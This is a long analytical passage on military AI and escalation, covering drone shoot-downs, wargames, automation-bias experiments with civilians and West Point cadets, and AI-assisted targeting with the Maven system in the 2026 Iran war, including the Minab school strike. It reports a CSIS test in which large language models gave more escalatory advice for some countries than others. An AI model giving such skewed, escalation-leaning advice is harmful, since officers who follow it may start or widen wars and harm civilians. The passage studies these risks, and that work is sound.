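Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Game of Drones*, expects states to send drones into rivals' airspace more often because doing so risks no pilots. He points out that China routinely flies drones near disputed islands in the East China Sea to challenge Japan's claims. A rival can shoot down a drone to register an objection, impress its own public and learn about the other side's equipment, with less fear of reprisal than if it shot down a crewed aircraft. In a further wargame, he found that leaders who expect no retaliation are more willing to shoot down a rival's drones.

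Whether drones reduce the overall risk of retaliation depends on the size of these effects. Suppose a government sends drones five times as often as it would have sent pilots, and its rival is twice as likely to shoot each one down. The government will lose ten times as many aircraft, so the overall risk falls only if each loss is less than a tenth as likely to lead to retaliation.

The multipliers are invented, but they show what the games would need to establish. All four drone teams held back, but if drone teams in general recommended strikes one time in five, four in a row would still hold back 41% of the time. A one-in-five rate would be much lower than in the crewed games but still too high in this example.

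Lin-Greenberg also cautions that repeated losses may bring a harsher response, particularly from a state with a small fleet that is losing its ability to watch a border. Such a state might tolerate the first three shoot-downs and retaliate for the fourth, which would be inadvertent escalation because its rival, having seen no reaction to the first three, expected none.

*Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a paper by the American naval research organisation CNA, is less hopeful. It finds that uncrewed systems can increase deliberate escalation by giving governments new hostile options that put none of their own people at risk. They can also increase inadvertent escalation, because states have not settled how existing thresholds apply to them. Navies that disagree about a craft's legal status will also disagree about how serious it is to seize it. When China seized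 the American underwater drone in 2016, it called the craft a hazard to navigation, while Washington called the seizure unlawful.

According to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg argues in a later book that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". Destroying a drone is harsher than sending a protest but milder than killing a crew. This option lets an angry government respond less severely, but it also lets a cautious one take a hostile step it would otherwise have avoided.

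### Real shoot-downs, 2015 to 2023

Two incidents between Turkey and Russia in 2015 closely resembled Lin-Greenberg's experiment. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with airstrikes in Syria on rebels and supply convoys that Turkey supported. Both incidents involved the same countries and the same border, but Russia may have been less patient after the first.

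Writers on drones most often cite the incident of 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large US Navy surveillance drone. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, and the United States denied it. Relations were already bad after President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, and the drone had cost about $130 million. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the lack of a crew ultimately kept the shoot-down from starting a wider war. Trump's remarks support this. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a pilot would have made "a big, big difference". The United States retaliated with a cyberattack instead of bombing Iran.

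However, Trump wrote the next day that he had stopped a strike on three sites ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. He called that disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. The United States had therefore prepared a lethal response even though the drone had no crew, and a late question about Iranian deaths seems to have changed his mind. Lin-Greenberg's players could compare the expected deaths with the loss of a drone from the start.

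The episode gives less support to the idea that militaries send drones where they would not send pilots. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said that an American P-8 patrol aircraft with about 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone and that Iran chose not to shoot at the P-8. If he was right, the Navy was also risking a crew in the area. His account fits the second step better, since Iran had two targets and chose the one without people.

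A later case ended more quietly. In March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. According to the US military, the jets dumped fuel on the drone and one struck its propeller, and its operators brought it down in the water. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador, released video of the encounter and continued its drone flights, but did not retaliate militarily. Lin-Greenberg's findings would predict this response, but so would Russia's nuclear weapons and the US effort to stay out of the war in Ukraine. The Russian pilots' method also left room to call the collision an accident, and Moscow denied any contact.

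### When a pilot flies alongside

Lin-Greenberg limits his claim to drones that replace crewed aircraft, but the US Air Force is developing uncrewed wingmen, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to accompany piloted ones. A rival who fires at the wingman may hit the piloted aircraft, or may be unable to tell the two apart on radar. Even a shot that hits only the wingman endangers the pilot, and the officers in Lin-Greenberg's survey wanted a stronger response to an attack on a crewed aircraft even when the pilot returned safely.

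Using mixed formations of crewed and uncrewed aircraft changes who decides how to respond to an attack, which may matter more than the change in who is at risk. Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to debate in an operations centre, and several members began with more aggressive ideas than their teams adopted. In a mixed formation, the first person to respond is a pilot who has just seen a missile destroy a nearby aircraft. The pilot may have only a few seconds to decide, and has good reason to expect another missile. The American F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot radar in 2003 was in much the same position, and he was wrong about who was threatening him.

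Some arguments point the other way. If crewed forces deter better, as Wong and colleagues suggest, a pilot's presence may discourage a rival from shooting. And if the rival can tell the aircraft apart, it can shoot at the uncrewed one instead of the crewed one. Hajizadeh's account of the P-8 describes that choice, but it comes from one side, and the two American aircraft were not working as a team the way a pilot and an uncrewed wingman would.

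Forces are likely to send machines ahead of people. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), players had both robotic and crewed ground vehicles and used the robotic ones as armed scouts. The first loss in such a force would probably be a machine, with people positioned close behind it.

A restrained response to one incident can also lead to crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together in the next. One of Lin-Greenberg's drone teams avoided strikes but planned to send fighter jets to escort future drones, and threatened force if Katunia attacked again. The plan would have put pilots back within reach of the missiles after committing their government to retaliate. If the game were scored after one move, this would count as a mild response.

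### Uncertainty about a rival's AI

What the other side believes about a machine can also affect a crisis. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examined this in early 2023 with a randomised trial, which Benjamin Jensen and two colleagues describe in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. They recruited 29 players, each with at least ten years in national security, for two tabletop exercises. The players led Green State, a nuclear power and treaty ally of Orange State. Their rival, Purple State, also had nuclear weapons and was in a maritime dispute with Orange.

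Jensen and colleagues divided the players at random into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that only one group was told the extent of Purple's AI capabilities. Neither group knew that the researchers had scripted Purple's moves to escalate whatever the players did. The first round was a crisis without fighting. In the second, Purple struck Orange's bases and killed four Green advisers. In the third, Purple launched conventional strikes across the region, hitting Green's early-warning radars and bomber airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

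In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups did not differ significantly in the instruments they chose or in how forceful their choices were. The players who knew about Purple's AI leaned towards the mildest signals, choosing them ten times, compared with four in the other group. The uninformed players favoured mid-range moves, which made up 60% of their choices, compared with 36% for the informed players. Jensen and colleagues interpret these moves as probes of the rival's capabilities.

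The groups also did not differ significantly in which part of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. The only significant difference came in the third round, when players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while the others chose more aggressive conventional attacks because they thought these might end the fighting sooner.

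Jensen and colleagues conclude that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but their evidence is weaker than one would expect from a randomised trial. A trial with 29 players can miss moderate effects, so a lack of significant differences does not mean that AI had no influence. The one significant difference they found could be due to chance. They made at least six comparisons, and if these were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about one in four.

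The trial also did not test human–machine teaming, because the players had no AI advising them and commanded no autonomous weapons. They read an intelligence estimate about the other side, so the trial measured how experienced people respond to uncertainty about a rival's software. The players gave a believable explanation, that they attacked the weapons Purple might use to hit back because they could not tell how it made decisions.

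Players in both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors towards Purple, and some worried that Purple's AI might mistake this for preparation for an attack. Jensen and colleagues are not very concerned, because wars are rare and an algorithm that learns from past data would treat extra surveillance as routine. This holds only if the software takes the base rate into account. The Patriot system's software did not, and it misidentified a descending Tornado aircraft as a missile. A warning system designed above all to avoid missing an attack may behave more like Patriot than like the cautious algorithm Jensen and colleagues describe.

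### Damage, casualties and misperception

In 2026 the Atlantic Council, working with the NATO Office of the Chief Scientist, studied how adversaries might counter military AI and whether doing so would bring a conflict closer to nuclear use. The foresight study combined expert interviews, scenario exercises and an off-the-record workshop in Washington. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, the resulting report, finds that using AI in an attack does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, and that governments respond instead to the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties.

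The workshop participants considered an AI-enabled mass drone attack in the Baltic region. They preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They thought that detonating a nuclear weapon to disable the drones' electronics with its electromagnetic pulse would be highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO. These opinions came from a discussion that had no comparison groups, unlike the studies by Lin-Greenberg and CSIS.

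A drone's lack of a crew encourages restraint when the drone is destroyed, but has little bearing on the response when the drone kills people. In January 2024, for example, a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and the United States responded with airstrikes on dozens of targets in Iraq and Syria.

The Atlantic Council expects AI to affect escalation through error. Fast systems leave commanders less time to think, and a decision-support system that takes in noisy data can leave them more confused. It can also be hard to tell whether a complex system has failed or an adversary has interfered with it. If an uncrewed boat with three navies nearby turns and rams a patrol vessel, the boat's owner may not know for days whether the cause was a software fault, jamming or an intruder in its control system, but the government whose sailors are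 in the water has to decide how to respond before then.

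## Experiments on how far officers follow a machine's advice

A decision-support system affects a conflict only through the people who act on its output, so the risk of escalation depends partly on how readily officers accept it. Patriot crews accepted false tracks in 2003, while the crew of the Vincennes disregarded accurate data in 1988. Researchers have since tried to measure both tendencies by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and recording how they respond.

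### Two opposite errors

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Whether a response counts as an error depends on whether the advice was right:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Correct use | Automation bias, as when a Patriot crew fired on the British Tornado |
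| **The person rejects it** | Algorithm aversion, as when the Vincennes crew disregarded accurate altitude data | Correct rejection |

Experiments on how far officers follow a machine's advice have to count both automation bias, which is accepting wrong advice, and the opposite error of rejecting correct advice. Either error can start a fight. An officer may shoot down a harmless helicopter by believing a wrong label or by doubting a correct one. Training against one error can also make the other worse, since an officer who learns to doubt every alarm will doubt the true ones. If an experiment counted only automation bias, an officer who ignored all advice would appear to make no errors.

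### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Each sample represented the country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where the samples covered only city dwellers.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, each partly hidden and shown for only 10 or 7 seconds. In eight of the nine conditions, they then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either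 having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested. They also randomised whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. They did so most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still being tested, they changed their answer more often for an AI than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people regard even an unfinished algorithm as less prone to mistakes than a half-trained analyst.

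Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that participants' responses to AI advice varied with how much they knew about AI. They scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. They estimate that people with the lowest combined scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

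The upper end of the curve, including the fall to 16%, is the least certain part because it depends on a small group. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people in the whole sample answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The factors in the statistical models also explain very little of the variation in who changed an answer.

A participant who changed a wrong answer on correct AI advice was fixing a mistake, not showing automation bias. In their appendix, Horowitz and Kahn report that, among participants who had done badly during practice, about 50% of the changes prompted by AI advice were improvements for those with the least background in AI, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped them tell good advice from bad.

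People who had failed every practice round changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with perfect practice scores. The people least able to check the AI relied on it most, which is worrying for armies that reassign operators before they become experts, as the US Army does with its Patriot crews.

### West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn used civilians because they saw no reason to expect military personnel to perform such a simple identification task differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested that assumption in *What is Human in Judgment?* In May 2025 they ran the same experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. All the cadets were taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. The researchers compared their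 results with those of the 702 participants in the 2022 data who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, which would understate how often people followed its advice when it was wrong. A second analysis used only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes towards AI. The rate was then 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). On both measures, cadets made this error less than half as often as civilians.

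Cadets and civilians rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate (44.4% and 45.1%). Kahn and colleagues conclude that people are much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them less averse to algorithms.

That conclusion probably relies on an inflated count of rejections. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds included it. Kahn and colleagues analysed 516. They say they included only rounds where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the total suggests that they included nearly all the rounds with AI advice. The advice should have been right in about half of the 516, or 258, and the researchers counted 229 rejections of it. Many of those cadets had probably already given the right answer and had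 nothing to change. If cadets were right 77% of the time, as in the practice rounds, about 199 of the 229 "rejections" were agreements and only about 30 were refusals. The figure of 30 is a rough estimate, but the true rate of aversion among cadets is unclear, and so is whether it matches that of civilians.

Kahn and colleagues offer several reasons why future officers might judge AI better. West Point teaches all cadets about military technology and AI, and cadets expect to use such systems in life-or-death situations. The cadets also had more background in AI than the civilians and a more nuanced view of it. They were more enthusiastic about its benefits, but more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people. Among the civilians, the share who agreed was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed.

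The data do not fully support this explanation. In the statistical model, neither background in AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. Other differences between the groups may account for the gap. The cadets were all at an American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians, although the model adjusts for sex. The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues think the delay matters little because recognising an aircraft does not require knowledge of AI. However, deciding whether to believe an AI might require it, and people had much more experience of AI's mistakes by 2025. The researchers accept that they cannot prove training made the difference.

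Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested as when they described it as still being tested. Whether it was described as a person or a machine made little difference. Young civilians responded to neither description. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of justified confidence. It would be sensible in ordinary life, but in the experiment the description had no connection with accuracy, because the researchers had randomised which advice was right. Such descriptions can also leave out faults that the tests found, as the training of Patriot crews did.

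### What a survey cannot show about combat

Wrong answers in these experiments had no consequences, so it is unclear how officers would treat a machine's advice in real danger. Fear might make them rely on it more, or it might make them ignore it and act on what they already expected, as investigators concluded the Vincennes crew had done.

The order of events also differed. Participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and people often stick to a position they have already taken. A Patriot operator saw the machine's classification first and could not see the aircraft. Advice that arrives first can shape how a person interprets what follows.

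The advice in the survey was also wrong about half the time, because the researchers randomised it, whereas most military systems that reach service are right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People with long experience of a reliable system see little point in checking it. The survey therefore probably understates how often an experienced operator would accept a rare mistake.

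Kahn and colleagues also point out that they could test only one form of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. They could not test whether people fail to act when a machine wrongly raises no alarm. Their results also do not distinguish participants who came to believe that an enemy aircraft was friendly from those who came to believe that a friendly aircraft was an enemy, although only the second mistake leads someone to shoot.

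Participants worked alone, whereas officers work under procedures and superiors. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing orders tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation and would occur even if each person's own trust in the software were well calibrated. The Army's 2002 guidance on Patriot was somewhat like such orders.

Even if officers rarely accept wrong advice, the errors add up when software produces many recommendations. Suppose a headquarters receives 20 wrong recommendations in a crisis, and an officer has the cadets' 8.3% probability of accepting each one, independently of the others. The chance that the officer accepts at least one is 82%.

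### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers who were much closer than cadets to commanding large units. They were attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw their generals and admirals, and most were between 36 and 55 years old.

In October 2023 he asked them to imagine a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong opponent. Each officer read nine descriptions of the technology and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The descriptions combined nine features at random, including what the AI was for, how precise it was, how much human control it allowed, how many civilians died and who regulated it. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the features vary independently, so researchers can estimate how much each one raises or lowers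 trust.

Greater precision increased officers' trust in AI. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for moderately precise systems and 0.70 for the most precise, a difference of a little under half a point on the original five-point scale. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) and for protection (0.66) than for strikes, and more when people kept some control over it. They considered civilian deaths, lives saved on their own side and the contribution to the mission, and they trusted AI more when international rules governed its use.

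Lushenko presents this as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer uncritically to machines. The officers did make distinctions, but he measured what they said about trust and gave them no advice to follow or reject. The descriptions also stated how precise the system was and how the operation turned out, which an officer in a crisis would not know. Someone who sensibly trusts a more precise system may still accept a wrong recommendation if the developer's precision figure came from conditions unlike those of the crisis.

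The experiments did not directly test strategic decisions. Officers judged descriptions of a technology used in the field, on the ground, in the air or in space, including for strikes. None of the descriptions involved a program advising a president whether to retaliate. Lushenko argues that officers probably judge AI by similar factors at every level of command, citing research on senior British officers, but he warns against generalising too far.

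### Escalatory advice and the final say

An experiment at CSIS bears more directly on escalation. According to Yasir Atalan, a researcher there, an AI gave officers either escalatory or non-escalatory recommendations, and the escalatory advice led to more escalatory choices. No AI had advised the players in the 2023 CSIS trial.

Atalan gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The effect's importance would depend on what the officers would have chosen without advice, and on whether the same recommendation from a human adviser would have influenced them as much. If so, the result would mostly concern advice in general. It would still matter for AI, because many headquarters could be using the same program with the same leaning, while human advisers differ from one another.

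CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* tested eight large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and found that some favoured escalation more than others. All eight recommended more escalatory responses for the United States, Britain and France than for Russia and China. If officers respond to advice as Atalan says, a defence ministry's choice of model also influences how its officers will respond in a crisis, even if they make every decision themselves.

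Governments often point to the person's final say as a safeguard. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call it a flawed presumption that such software preserves human judgement because it shapes the use of force without carrying it out. The aircraft experiments support their view. Every participant who received advice had complete control over the final answer, yet at the estimated rate, 1,000 wrong recommendations would lead cadets to abandon a right answer about 83 times. The final say limits the influence of both right and wrong recommendations but does not remove it. Right recommendations also correct human mistakes, so removing the software could leave a staff worse off overall.

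Those experiments allowed only two answers, but military decisions come in degrees, and an officer can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Suppose a program recommends striking ten sites after a border clash, and the commander thinks this excessive and approves four. An observer who recorded only whether the commander accepted the recommendation would count this as a correct rejection, although the commander might not have struck anything if the program had not suggested ten.

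The choice of options a program offers can have the same effect. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, lists "option framing" among the things that commanders need to understand about AI. After a rival seizes an uncrewed boat, for example, a program might offer three responses: jamming the rival's radar, boarding one of its vessels or firing warning shots. A cautious officer who chose jamming as the mildest of the three would appear to have shown restraint, even though a staff working without the list might have started with a telephone call.

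A recommendation can also carry more weight when nobody can see the reasoning behind it. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that opaque recommendations from decision-support systems can bias a decision-maker towards acting. An officer who could see that a warning depended on one doubtful radar track would know what to check. Without that information, the officer has to accept or reject the whole warning, and rejecting it means risking responsibility for ignoring a real attack.

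A headquarters could observe this influence by borrowing from the design of the aircraft experiments. If officers write down what they would do before the software displays its recommendation, a reviewer can compare that with their final choice and see how far the advice moved them. A crew facing a missile does not have time for this, but a staff deciding how to respond to a seized boat usually does.

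## Maven and the pace of targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The aircraft experiments gave people one recommendation at a time, but a headquarters in a large war may handle hundreds in a day. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of targets struck at more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. American staffs planned with the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by Palantir. A strike on the first day hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people. That strike has become the main case in a dispute over whether faster targeting makes a war harder to control.

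### From sensor data to a proposed strike

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, an image-tagging programme the Pentagon began in 2017. According to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* (2026), the newer system combines satellite images, drone footage, intercepted communications and other intelligence. Its software classifies possible targets, ranks them, and suggests weapons and an order of attack. Staff can query the data in plain language through large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

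People do much of the work before and after the software ranks anything. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual process for a fixed site. Analysts add it to a target list that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has built up over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list separately from the legal review of the software. In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers check each target again and can ask for a computer comparison of old and new images if something seems odd. A commander then decides whether to strike.

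It is unclear how many of the first day's targets the software proposed. Albergotti's sources said the military's AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets, and the Minab site would already have been on the list. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets that day. Both accounts could be true if the software mainly selected and ranked sites that analysts had listed years earlier.

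Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his staff used "a variety of advanced AI tools", without naming them. According to Arab News, he claimed the tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That puts a human in the loop for every strike, but leaves open how long that person had to decide and what information they could see.

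### Review time per target

The command has not published how many people reviewed targets, so this calculation is illustrative and uses an invented number of reviewers. If 20 reviewers were on duty at all times, they would have 28,800 minutes a day between them, or about 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. After the first day, the average fell to about 410 targets a day.

| Reviewers on duty at all times (invented) | Minutes per target, first day | Minutes per target, later days |
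|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 17 |
| 20 | 29 | 70 |
| 50 | 72 | 174 |

If two people check each target independently, each has half as much time per target. But the attackers chose the date, so reviewers could start early, and reviewing over 48 hours instead of 24 would double the time per target for the first day's strikes.

If comparing a recent satellite image with an older one takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 sites takes about 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 14 people, so the size of the attack does not by itself explain why nobody noticed a school. A Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to decide because a missile might have been coming. Here the time available depended largely on how many reviewers the command assigned and when it closed the target list.

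### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises a Bloomberg News investigation. Counts of the dead differ. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 and Michigan Public (2026) at least 165. KEYT reported that Iranian state media counted 182 dead, 168 of them children and 14 adults. Later totals are lower, with The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* giving more than 150, including at least 123 children, and O'Connor giving 156, including 120 children. Arab News gives 168 as the total killed, so some outlets may have mistaken the Iranian count of children for the total.

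The site had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. An American analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but the tool the analyst used had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder describes. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

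Reporters' sources disagree about why nobody caught the error in February. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalise targets and that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff. They also said that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three people told CNN that staff, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the target-development platform had built-in alerts.

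According to Bloomberg, staff took the absence of a warning from the software as reassurance, the form of automation bias that the experiments with West Point cadets could not test. According to CNN, staff had the warnings and disregarded them, which is closer to the opposite error. Both may have happened at different stages, but better alerts would help only in the first case.

Albergotti's sources blame people alone. They said analysts missed subtle changes in the images and overlooked public information, and that AI would probably not have made this mistake. An internet search might have revealed the school, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

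### Findings and allegations

Most public information about the Pentagon's inquiry comes from anonymous officials. In March one of them told reporters that a preliminary assessment had found the United States responsible, and the military opened a formal investigation. Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, according to KEYT, but an official said the command needed to look further because the failures went back years. Cooper later testified that the deaths "correlated" with an American attack, which is not an admission of responsibility.

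In October the Pentagon described the investigation as ongoing, although officials had said it was nearly complete for several months. Sources told Bloomberg that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had still not released the report in late November.

Whether AI helped to select the school also remains officially unanswered. Arab News noted in mid-September that the United States had not disclosed this, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) still described the question as unresolved on 23 October. It also says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. Even if it did, the software may only have passed on what the database contained. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab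 school strike* (2026) notes that reporters have not shown that software chose the school on its own.

On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's view that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the mission's report is not binding.

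The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This fits poorly with Albergotti's account of a fixed target taken from an old list. If the attackers were after one person, they may have had a deadline, and reviewers would have been under more pressure than the arithmetic above suggests.

Central Command changed its procedures without waiting for the report. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarising Bloomberg, says that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use, but it still cannot correct the official database. Staff also draw on more public information and follow stricter rules for refreshing planned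 targets.

Suppose, as an invented example, that five of 1,000 planned targets are wrong, and that the software flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It would raise about 54 flags, four of them correct. Checking them at half an hour each would take 27 hours of work, or under an hour and a half for 20 people. That would be worthwhile if staff took every flag seriously. But only about one flag in 13 would be correct, and staff who keep finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss them, as CNN's sources say some did before Minab.

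### The triage trap

About six weeks before the war, Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argued in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that ranking software also determines which options a commander never sees. A final human decision does not remove this weakness. With automation bias, the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software ranks highest. In the triage trap, the commander never sees the alternatives and can only approve or reject the target on the screen.

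Suppose a headquarters has 3,000 candidate sites and its software shows the commander the top 1,000. The commander can reject any of these but cannot compare them with the other 2,000. The list also does not include the option of waiting a day to see whether the other side offers talks. The commander could approve every site for good reasons and still never consider a smaller attack.

Training people to be sceptical does little about this, since they cannot consider options they have not seen. Talbert wants doctrine to specify when software must display competing explanations, other targets or its uncertainty, even if that slows targeting. He also suggests hiding the software's confidence score until an analyst has recorded a judgement. That would limit undue deference to the software, but the analyst would still be judging a target the software had selected, and Talbert accepts that such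 measures cannot fully prevent the trap.

Human staffs have always filtered what reaches a commander, so the problem predates software. Talbert calls it institutional and blames organisations that prize speed for making it worse. Software changes two things. A commander can ask a staff officer what the briefing left out, but there may be no usable record of what the software ranked lower. The same omissions also reach every headquarters that uses the system.

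The Minab case fits the argument only in part. The reviewers apparently never saw the 2019 note that would have pointed to a school, but the note was lost years before the war because two databases were not connected, not because ranking software removed it. Requiring Maven to show competing explanations would have helped only if Maven could search the tool that held the note.

Talbert's other evidence, offered as an illustration and not as proof, is also suggestive at best. In a training exercise, an AI monitoring hotel cameras gave low priority to the feed that showed a disguised man leaving by a side exit, and an analyst found him only by rewinding the footage.

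### Does speed raise or lower the risk?

Faster targeting could drive escalation by leaving less time to notice an error before repeating it. Some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, but evidence that old intelligence was partly to blame emerged about a week later. By then American forces had struck thousands more targets, presumably using the same databases. According to the commentary on civilian harm, no rule required a pause. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that past mistakes often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing methods can speed up such errors.

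Speed can also leave commanders too little time to consider whether a lawful strike is wise. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British practice a legal adviser judges whether a strike is lawful and a policy adviser judges whether it is wise. Legal rules are fairly well defined, but there is no fixed rule for judging whether a strike will anger a third country or split a coalition, so a lawful strike can cause inadvertent escalation. A rival also needs time to signal its intentions. If a government takes two days to agree on an offer to stop, and its opponent hits 400 targets a day, the opponent will have hit 800 more targets by the time the offer arrives.

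Reports about Israel's Lavender system show how cursory human review can become. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, which identified suspected Hamas members, even though it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. War on the Rocks (2026) cites officers who spent about 20 seconds on each target. Israel denies the allegations against its army.

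The opposing argument is that faster staff work gives commanders more time to think. Cooper said AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise", and War on the Rocks warns of escalation but accepts that the tools free people for more complex work. Talbert says the US Air Force has tested targeting tools that save time while directing people's attention to the right evidence. He also thinks missile defence may need machine speed, because delay can be fatal.

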